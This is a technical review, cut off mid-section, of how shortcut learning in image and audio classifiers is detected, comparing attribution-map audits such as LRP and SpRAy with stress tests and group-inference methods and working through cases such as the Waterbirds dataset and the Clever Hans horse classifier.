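# Finding shortcuts in trained models: attribution audits compared with stress tests and group-robustness methods

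## What counts as a shortcut, and what counts as detecting one?

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects inputs such as photographs or X-rays, labels each with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The procedure doesn't dictate how the model reaches an answer, so if some cue in the data happens to go along with the label, the model can score well by using that cue and learn little about the task itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token on the image, and predicted disease from how common pneumonia was there. Such a model stops working when the cue no longer predicts the label, which may happen as soon as a new hospital starts using it.

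A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and that the model relies on, but that has no valid connection to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which are in the data and become shortcuts only when a model bases its decisions on them. Finding a suspicious correlation in a dataset therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on it. The correlation may come from the world (waterbirds do tend to live near water) or from the way someone gathered the data, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection carries the same photographer's signature.

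Whether a feature counts as valid evidence is a judgement that depends on the task. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water behind the bird would be the valid evidence and the bird would be the distraction. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers object to a correlation. About 44% objected that it would not hold on new data, 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful and 18% that a human would not use it, with many papers giving more than one reason. Only 12 papers used a causal definition. So no detection method can establish a shortcut by itself. It can show that a model uses a hospital's marker, but someone who knows the field has to determine that the marker is not a sign of disease.

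### A worked example

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the cue. Take a simplified version with 1,000 images, and a model that uses the background and nothing else:

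| Group | Images | Accuracy of a model that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 490 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 0% |
| Landbirds on water | 10 | 0% |
| Landbirds on land | 490 | 100% |

A *group* is all examples that share a class label and a value of the shortcut cue, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The groups of ten are *minority groups*, which are rare and have a cue that points to the wrong label.

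On a test set with the same proportions, this model classifies 980 of 1,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 98%. Its *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies on the groups with each group counted equally, is 50%, no better than chance. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

Real models can come very close to this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used the same 49/1/1/49 split for several datasets of 1,000 images. In the simplest, the model had to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of images. The model scored 97.5% on the 200 validation images, with an average group accuracy of 49.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. It must therefore have misclassified all four minority images and one other image.

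Models often rely on a shortcut only partly. The standard model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in 2019 reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, so it must have made some use of the bird as well as the background. The same analysis applies to systems other than image classifiers. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), the cue is a pair of answer tags that accompanies factual questions during an AI agent's training. The agent learns to associate the tags with web search, and runs a search even when they follow a mathematics problem that calls for code.

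### Why the usual test score stays high

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model settings θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from the label. Every example has the same weight. In the bird example the minority groups supply 20 of the 1,000 terms, so a rule based on the background removes most of the loss. A large network can then memorise the remaining twenty images, so a perfect training score, even in every group, is no evidence that a model has learned the task. The squares model of Delzer and Bender memorised its minority images. It classified every training image correctly, including the eight in each minority group, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced set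 of 1,600 new images was 1.8%.

Developers hold some data back for testing because training scores overstate how well a model performs on new data. They usually split the collection at random, so the held-out part has the same correlation between bird and background. Overall accuracy there is a weighted sum of the four group accuracies, with weights 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. A model that recognises birds properly and errs on 2% of each group scores 98%, and so does the model that uses only the background. Collecting more images in the same proportions will not distinguish the two models.

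Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it could have done so by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). When the researchers moved the objects around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had relied on location.

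The held-out set contains the evidence, because it includes the twenty wrong answers. But calculating group accuracies requires a background label for each image, and hardly anyone adds those labels without already suspecting the background. Group accuracies are also unreliable when groups are small. With two validation images per minority group, as Delzer and Bender had, one lucky answer moves a group's accuracy from 0% to 50%.

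### What an audit can deliver

"Detecting a shortcut" can mean at least four things, and conflating them causes much confusion. An audit may show that something is wrong, for example that the bird model does badly on photographs from a new source. It may identify the cue, in this case the background. It may prove that the model relies on that cue, because the answer flips when the auditor swaps water for land. Or it may list the affected examples, which here are the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water.

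Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, note that tests on differently distributed data can reveal failures without locating the part of the image responsible. They add that a search for failing subsets can return a set of images without showing whether the errors come from one cue, several cues or a lack of usable evidence. Knowing that a system fails may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy it, but a developer who wants to repair it needs more, because many repair methods require a group label for each example.

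A model's reliance on a shortcut can be proved with a fairly exact test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" for a cue that accompanies one class. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to that class, add the cue, and record the fraction that the model then assigns to the class. They treat a model as reliant if the score is above 0.85 and as clean if it is below 0.1 for every cue tested. The background-only bird model would score 1, because putting water behind any bird it had called a landbird would change its output to "waterbird".

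That calculation is possible only when someone already suspects a particular cue. A method's success at confirming a suspected cue is little evidence that it can discover an unsuspected one. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis that in fact relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs. An engineer who suspects the tag can pick out images that carry it and check whether the model responds to it. An engineer who has never thought about tags may examine only images without them, and so never see the cue the model relies on.

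They measure detection separately for known and unknown cues. For a known cue, they compare a method's explanations of images that contain the cue with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. For an unknown cue, they use images without it and compare explanations from a model that relies on the cue with those from a model that doesn't. If the explanations look alike, an engineer inspecting them has no reason to suspect that the first model relies on the cue.

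### When another method is worth adding

*Sensitivity* is the share of real shortcuts that a method detects. A *false alarm* is an audit result that points to a shortcut the model does not rely on. Estimating sensitivity or the false-alarm rate requires models whose shortcuts are known, so researchers commonly plant a cue in the training data, check that the model relies on it, and train clean models for comparison.

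High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a test improves on existing ones. Medical researchers have already addressed this problem. In *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, Leeflang and Reitsma (2018) note that a test that finds 70% of patients with a disease may be competing with existing tests that also find 70%. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) distinguish three roles for a new test. It may replace an old test, come first as a cheap filter (triage), or follow the existing tests as an add-on. They say that researchers can judge an add-on meant to find more cases by studying only patients who tested negative on the existing tests and counting the extra true and false positives.

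A method's *added detection* is the share it catches of the shortcuts that the other tests in use miss. Suppose researchers plant one shortcut in each of 100 models. Testing on outside data catches 80. Inspecting attribution maps catches 75, a sensitivity of 75%, but all 75 are among the 80 already caught, so its added detection is zero. A third method catches only 30 of the 100, but 12 of those are among the 20 that outside data missed. Its sensitivity is 30% and its added detection is 60%. An auditor who already tests on outside data should prefer the third method, provided that its false alarms are tolerable, since an auditor who acts on a positive result from any method will also act on every method's false alarms.

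Overlap of this kind is a reason to consider dropping a test. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, recommend that studies of medical tests report how strongly the results of different tests correlate, and discuss leaving one out where the correlation is strong. The decision is more complicated for shortcuts because the tests may provide different information. In the example, attribution maps add no warnings, but they might still reveal the cue behind some of the 80 warnings that the outside data produced. What a test adds therefore has to be counted separately for each kind of information the audit is meant to provide.

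### The four routes

An *attribution map* gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a sound segment) a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the model's output. An *attribution audit* is an inspection of these maps, one at a time or clustered over a dataset, to find out whether the model relies on a shortcut. In the best-known example, an audit revealed that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

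A *stress test* is any test on data chosen or altered so that a shortcut would no longer help. One kind is the *external test*, which uses data from a site, period or source that supplied no training data. A fall in accuracy on an external test can be a sign that the model relies on a cue nobody has thought of, but it may also have other causes.

A *counterfactual edit*, also a form of stress test, changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest fixed to see whether the output changes. It is the most direct way to prove that a model relies on a feature, but the tester usually has to decide beforehand which feature to change.

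*Group inference* means guessing which examples belong to minority groups without labels for the cue, usually from the model's errors. In *Just Train Twice*, for example, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) first train a deliberately limited model and collect the training examples it misclassifies, the *error set*. They expect minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, to be heavily represented there.

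## How does an attribution audit work, and what has it found?

An attribution audit begins with software that computes attribution maps. Several formulas are in use, and they measure different things, so two maps of the same decision can disagree even if both are computed correctly.

### How software computes a map

Write f(x) for the model's score for one class, such as "horse", on an input x with parts x₁, x₂ and so on (for an image, the pixels). The simplest map is the *input gradient*:

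gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

It measures how fast the score changes when part i changes slightly. On images it often looks like speckle, because the gradient can jump between nearly identical inputs. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise εₖ to the input n times and averages the results:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

Both formulas measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not the same as how much a part contributed. Suppose the horse score rises by one point as a white copyright tag goes from brightness 0 to brightness 1, and then stays flat. At brightness 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the tag would cost a full point. *Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the real input:

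IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the tag, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the tag scores 2 × ½ = 1, which matches the one point it contributed. The scores of all parts add up to f(x) − f(x′). But the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black tag would score zero no matter how much the model relied on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be zero.

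*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually neuron i's activation times the connecting weight. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to f(x).

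A tiny network shows the procedure. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 for the shape of a horse and x₂ = 2 for the tag. Two hidden neurons compute a = x₁ + x₂ = 3 and b = 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, and the output is f = 2a + b = 10. Neuron a contributes 6 of the 10 points and neuron b contributes 4, so those are their relevances. Neuron a receives 1 from the shape and 2 from the tag, so its 6 points are split in that ratio. Neuron b receives 2 from each, so its 4 points are split equally.

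| | Horse shape | Tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance through neuron a | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Relevance through neuron b | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP score | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Input gradient | 4 | 3 | |

The gradient ranks the shape first and LRP ranks the tag first. A slightly clearer horse would raise the score more than a slightly brighter tag, but most of this particular score came from the tag. (Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero agrees with LRP here, because this network is linear for positive inputs.)

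In real networks some contributions are negative and the denominator can come close to zero, so practitioners choose among several variants of the LRP rule. The choice between LRP and the gradient can also matter. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied both to networks that learned to play the Atari game Breakout by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks. LRP assigned growing relevance to the tunnel as training went on, while the gradient maps gave it no weight and were strongest around the ball instead of on it.

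### The horse classifier

The same work contains the founding case of the attribution audit. Its title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed features of image patches and feeds the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

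The older Fisher vector classifier almost matched the network on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% against 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all other pictures. Horses were the Fisher vector classifier's fourth-best class, but its mean across all classes was much lower than the network's, at 59.99% against 72.12%.

In the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay mostly in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The researchers went back to the dataset and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from one online image repository. The benchmark had been widely used for almost a decade, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

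A highlighted tag was only a reason for suspicion, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to test whether the tag mattered. When they cut it out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's answer became "horse". They made these edits only to selected examples, but they also split the test pictures by whether they had a tag. The classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network recognised about the same share of both.

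The benchmark's own test set had not exposed the shortcut because about a fifth of its horse pictures also had the tag, so relying on the tag raised the test score. Comparing the two models class by class did not expose it either, because their scores differed most on birds, dogs and sheep, and horses looked unremarkable. Splitting the test set by tag would have revealed the problem, but only someone who already knew about the tags could have done that. Horse photographs from another source might also have revealed it. The evidence against the classifier came from maps and edits, so the case shows that maps can find such a cue, but it does not show that an external test would have missed it.

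### Clustering the maps

Viewing maps one by one is slow, and a viewer can easily miss a cue that only some images contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore devised *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class so that a person has only a few clusters to judge. The steps are:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class and shrink the maps to one small size. The researchers summed relevance over a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
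2. Build a similarity graph with one node per map. Set wᵢⱼ = 1 if either map is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise. For n maps they used k = log n.
3. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where W is the table of all the wᵢⱼ and D is a diagonal table with each map's number of links.
4. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the vectors v that satisfy Lv = λv with λ at or near zero. Put them side by side as columns. Row i then gives map i a short list of coordinates, its *spectral embedding*.
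5. Run an ordinary clustering method, such as k-means, on those coordinates.
6. Show a person images and maps from each cluster. That person decides what the cluster has in common and whether it is valid evidence.

The fourth step works because of an identity, vᵀLv = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)². If λ is close to zero, this sum must be small, so linked maps must have nearly equal entries in v. Take four maps, two that highlight a horse and two that highlight a tag, with a link inside each pair and none between the pairs:

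```
L =   1  -1   0   0
     -1   1   0   0
      0   0   1  -1
      0   0  -1   1
```

The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups, and the embedding can place both horse maps at (1, 0) and both tag maps at (0, 1). Real groups are rarely completely separate. A weak link of weight 0.1 between one horse map and one tag map changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one exact zero remains, but there is still a large jump from 0.095 to 2. This jump is called the *eigengap*, and its position still indicates two groups.

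On the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy produced four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the wooden hurdles of show jumping. The other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. They presumably separated because the tag falls in a different place once the maps have a common shape. Neither the raw images nor the deep network's maps split this way, so clustering the photographs alone would not have isolated the tag.

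SpRAy also revealed a partial shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by eye. They ranked the classes by eigenvalues to decide where to look, and the deep network's maps for "aeroplane" stood out. In one small cluster, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually produced plain blue bands in aeroplane pictures. To test whether the bands affected the score, they padded the pictures in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky-blue bands lowered it much less. In pictures of other things, plain bands raised the aeroplane score relative to the other padding methods. The shortcut was partial because the network did not depend mainly on the bands, which came from the researchers'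 own preparation of the images.

SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it works best when the same thing is in the same place in every image. For brain scans, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) therefore adds a step that warps every map onto a standard brain template. Position can't separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a handwritten digit. In such cases, Delzer and Bender recommend clustering relevance from a deeper layer of the network, where different channels tend to respond to different concepts. They trained a model on white digits, except that half of the zeros were red, and SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

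### Screening all of ImageNet

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, while ImageNet's standard version has 1,000. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) screened all 1,000 for cues strong enough to make a model predict a class when the object is absent. The screening took about 13 hours of one researcher's time.

Instead of clustering maps, they divided up the class score. A network's last layer computes the score for class k as a weighted sum of features. The researchers took the weighted features of all training images in the class and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. This lets them write the score as

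fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l. Components tend to correspond to subsets of the training images. One hummingbird component, for example, corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

For each class, the researcher looked at ten components. For each one, the screen showed a synthetic image that software had made by altering a grey square to raise αₗ, and the five training photographs with the highest αₗ. It also showed maps from Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse attribution map from a late layer of the network. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs consistently showed that same thing, and the maps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and yielded 337 candidates. After a second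 person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

The candidates then had to pass a test on new photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by αₗ and picked out ones that contained the cue but not the object. Four different classifiers labelled feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

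They turned 100 of the 322 cues into a benchmark, with 75 pictures each. Every picture had already fooled at least two of the four classifiers, so the benchmark shows that the errors exist but not how common they would be in use. It is more useful for comparing models. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher class probability to a genuine picture of the class than to a picture with only the cue, so 1 is perfect. The model used for the search scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a stronger network of the time, scored 0.803 when trained on the 1,000 classes alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Shortcuts found in one model had also appeared in others, which suggests that they come from the dataset.

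It is hard to say how much attribution maps contributed to these findings. Grad-CAM was one of three displays, and Neuhaus and colleagues think the components and their top photographs would in principle have been enough. An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, relied more heavily on maps. Its main criterion for calling a feature spurious was that most of five people judged the highlighted region to be off the object. It reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many, but missed the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues also note that adding noise to its "spurious" and "core" features made no significant difference to classification performance, so it is unclear how many of the 630 could trigger an error on their own.

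### Models trained without task labels

Many systems build on a foundation model, a large model that has learned a general representation of images or text without labels for any particular task. A shortcut in that representation can pass to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues audited several such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

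A foundation model has no class score to explain, so they explained similarity instead. The model turns an image x into a list of features Φ(x), and two images are similar if the product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ is large. A variant of LRP called BiLRP computes an LRP map for each feature in each image and multiplies them:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The result scores pairs of regions, one from each image, by how much they add to the similarity.

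The medical case used PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to radiology images and their captions. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on its features, with X-rays from two sources. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier was correct on all the test images from the larger source, which had no COVID-19 cases. On the smaller and more varied source, it gave a positive result for 40% of the images without COVID-19, though that was only 10 of 25. The BiLRP maps showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. The accuracy figures for each source were enough to reveal a problem, and the maps helped identify a likely cause. An auditor without records of where each image came from could have produced the maps but not those figures.

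The general-purpose model CLIP had the same weakness. Much of the similarity it computed between two pictures of garbage trucks came from a logo in the corner. When the researchers pasted the logo onto every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while an ordinary supervised network lost only 0.6 points. They then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. This is better evidence of the cause than the attribution map alone, because changing the suspected mechanism restored the lost accuracy.

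They also studied detectors that flag defective products by their distance from normal examples. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had earlier reported that every detector it examined was right for the wrong reasons at least some of the time. In the newer work, one simple detector missed 4% of defects. Its pixel maps mostly covered the real defect, with some relevance scattered over the background. When the researchers computed relevance for spatial frequencies as well as for pixels, they found that the scattered relevance came from very fine detail. They predicted that the detector would do worse on smoother images, and switched to a better resizing method that removes such detail. The detector then missed 26% of defects, even though image quality had improved.

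### A correlation in place of a viewer

People can't see some of the cues that networks use. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for instance, although clinicians generally can't say how, so a viewer has little basis for judging a highlighted patch of brain. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which replaces the viewer with a statistical test.

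OSCAR compares three models. The first is the model under audit, such as a detector of fluid around the lungs. The second performs the same task but was trained on data in which the suspected attribute, here sex, is balanced across the labels. The third predicts the attribute itself. OSCAR computes attribution maps for all three on the same test images, divides each image into regions, and ranks the regions by mean attribution. For each model, the median rank of each region across all images forms a profile of which regions matter most to its predictions.

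The audited model and the sex predictor might have similar profiles simply because both use the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore fits each of the two profiles to that of the balanced model by linear regression and keeps the residuals, e for the audited model and s for the sex predictor. The main score is the correlation between them across regions r:

ρ = Σᵣ eᵣsᵣ / √(Σᵣ eᵣ² · Σᵣ sᵣ²)

A value near 1 means that the audited model differs from the balanced one in the same regions that help predict sex. This overlap is greatest in the regions with the largest products eᵣsᵣ.

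Achara and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, using training sets in which the attribute almost always matched the label. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more training examples that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, while worst-group accuracy rose. A simpler check, which measured how well a linear classifier could read the attribute from the audited model's internal features, did much worse because a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. For faces, the classifier scored almost the same on the most biased model (0.982, where 1 is perfect) as on the balanced one (0.972).

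To use OSCAR, someone must name the suspected attribute, label the images with it, collect enough data to train a balanced model, and align the images so that a region means the same thing in each. Anyone who has those labels for a test set can also calculate worst-group accuracy, as Achara and colleagues did. That is a more direct way to detect a problem with a known attribute, so OSCAR's main contribution is to show where in the image the shortcut lies. Its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM map are correlated, so the p-values are probably too small.

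### What an auditor can get from a map

A single map can be enough for a warning if the image contains the cue and the viewer recognises it as odd. A clean-looking map is much weaker evidence that the model has no shortcut. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so a random sample of ten would have had roughly an 11% chance of including none. For a cue in 1% of images, a viewer needs about 300 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Clustering makes it easier to review many maps, but a person still has to judge what they show. The horse, ImageNet and foundation-model audits were also successes reported by people who knew the methods well. They give no false-alarm rate and don't show what a blinded user would have noticed.

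Attribution maps are more useful for locating a cue than for identifying it. Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every picture in a set of faces and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. The maps highlighted the watermark, but the cue was its boldness, which a viewer has to work out by comparing pictures. With the defect detector, even the location was of little use until the researchers computed relevance for frequencies.

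For proof, the researchers in the horse, aeroplane, bird-feeder and logo cases all went on to edit images or collect new ones. A map can still help researchers choose what to test, or cast doubt on a suspected shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their deep network did better on horse pictures with hurdles, which looked like a shortcut, but its maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tended to show horses from the front in mid-jump, and that pose may explain the better score.

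Attribution can also list the affected examples if a developer runs it on the whole dataset. SpRAy assigns every image to a cluster, and the component scores of Neuhaus and colleagues rank every training image by how much of the cue it contains. The developer can use either the clusters or the ranking instead of labelling the cue by hand, although Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles when the cue is complex or the minority groups are very small.

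## Do attribution maps expose a shortcut nobody suspected?

Attribution maps exposed an unsuspected shortcut in the case of the copyright tag in the horse pictures, but they have mostly done poorly in experiments with planted cues. They often highlight a visible cue, but they also highlight it in models that don't use it. People who see a bad model's maps tend to doubt the model without rejecting it.

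### A test with planted cues

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their three tasks were sorting hand X-rays into five age classes, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they altered the training images of a single class by adding a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag "MGH" to the pre-puberty class.

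They then compared "reliant" models, whose spurious score was above 0.85 for one cue, with "normal" models, which scored below 0.1 for all three cues. Adding the cue usually switched a reliant model's answer to the chosen class, so these models should be the easiest to expose.

Write Eᵣ for a map from the reliant model and Eₙ for one from the normal model, x⁺ for an image with the cue and x⁻ for an image without it. S is the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The measures are:

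- *Known-signal*: S(Eᵣ(x⁺), ideal), where the ideal map marks the cue and nothing else. High is good.
- *Cause-for-concern*: S(Eᵣ(x⁻), Eₙ(x⁻)). This compares the two models on cue-free images, and low is good.
- *False-alarm*: S(Eₙ(x⁺), Eᵣ(x⁺)). If this is high, the normal model looks as guilty as the reliant one. A variant, S(Eₙ(x⁺), ideal), compares the normal model's map directly with the ideal one.

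As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are their results for SmoothGrad, the averaged-gradient method:

| Cue and measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Tag, normal model against the ideal | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Tag, false-alarm | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
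| Tag, cause-for-concern | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Blur, known-signal | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Blur, false-alarm | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Blur, cause-for-concern | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the known-signal scores that maps can confirm a visible cue if the auditor already suspects it. The normal model's scores weaken even that conclusion. On the knee X-rays and the dog images, this model ignored the tag, yet its maps resembled the ideal "tag only" map about as closely as those of the model that relied on the tag. The difference was clearly larger than the standard errors only on the hand X-rays. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, had the best known-signal scores for the tag (0.76 to 0.88) but also the worst false-alarm scores (0.68 to 0.73). Results for the stripe were similar.

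The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues read them as a failure to reveal an unknown cue, but values of 0.33 to 0.41 count as weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, which should be a hopeful sign. Their tables lack the baseline needed to settle the matter. Two normal models that start from different random weights will also produce somewhat different maps. If the similarity between those maps is around 0.4 too, an engineer learns nothing from seeing that a reliant model's maps look different. If it is 0.8, the difference is a real warning.

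The blur result is clearer. The known-signal score never rose above 0.35 for any of the four attribution methods on any of the three tasks, although the models demonstrably relied on the blur. On blurred images, the SmoothGrad maps of reliant and normal models resembled each other more than the reliant model's maps resembled the blurred area. This is probably because blur is a property of a region and removes the edges that gradient maps tend to pick out. Even an auditor who already suspected blur could fail to find support for that hypothesis in such a map.

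Automating the search didn't help much either. ACE cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a possible concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

### Better results with the cue in view

Other experiments have produced results more favorable to attribution, at least for cues that the test images contain. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area in up to 100% of the positive cases. They tested six explanation methods on images whose predicted class changed depending on whether the cue was present, so the cue must have decided the prediction. They mainly measured what share of the cue's pixels ranked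 in the top 10% of pixels by attribution.

SHAP, which estimates contributions by switching image regions on and off in many combinations, did best among the methods that work on any trained classifier. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the thin lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its final decision on maps it generates, had the most balanced results and was the only one to show the lines in a way people could easily interpret. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model had learned the shortcut, which agrees with its poor false-alarm scores in the earlier study. Sun and colleagues recommended SHAP for checking ordinary classifiers, but they scored the maps against the known position of each cue and left tests with human viewers to future work.

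In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added recorded coughs to every "happy" utterance in an emotional speech dataset. The classifier's AUC for "happy" (the chance that it ranks a random happy clip above a random non-happy clip) rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it was evidently using the coughs. To explain a clip, they divided it into 100-millisecond segments, made about 3,000 versions with random stretches silenced, and recorded the classifier's score for each version. They then trained a random forest to predict the score from the pattern of silences, and ranked the segments by how much the forest depended on them. This ranking separated cough segments from the rest with an average AUC of 0.92.

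Bolaños and colleagues say that the explanations would expose the problem to a developer who knew nothing about it. That is plausible for coughs, because any listener can tell that a cough is not a sign of happiness. But the 0.92 applies only to the reliant model. In the one clip where they compare the two models, the normal model put most weight on the word "great" and some on the cough. They suggest that the cough did affect the normal model's score a little, because its training data contained very few coughs. The method also works by altering inputs and observing the output, so its success is partly evidence for counterfactual edits.

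### Does the highlight come from the model or the picture?

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map that highlights a watermark shows that the model learned to use watermarks. It compared three sets of networks that told cats from dogs. For the first set, a translucent watermark lay on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the label. For the second, it lay on half the pictures of each class and predicted nothing. The third set never saw a watermark in training.

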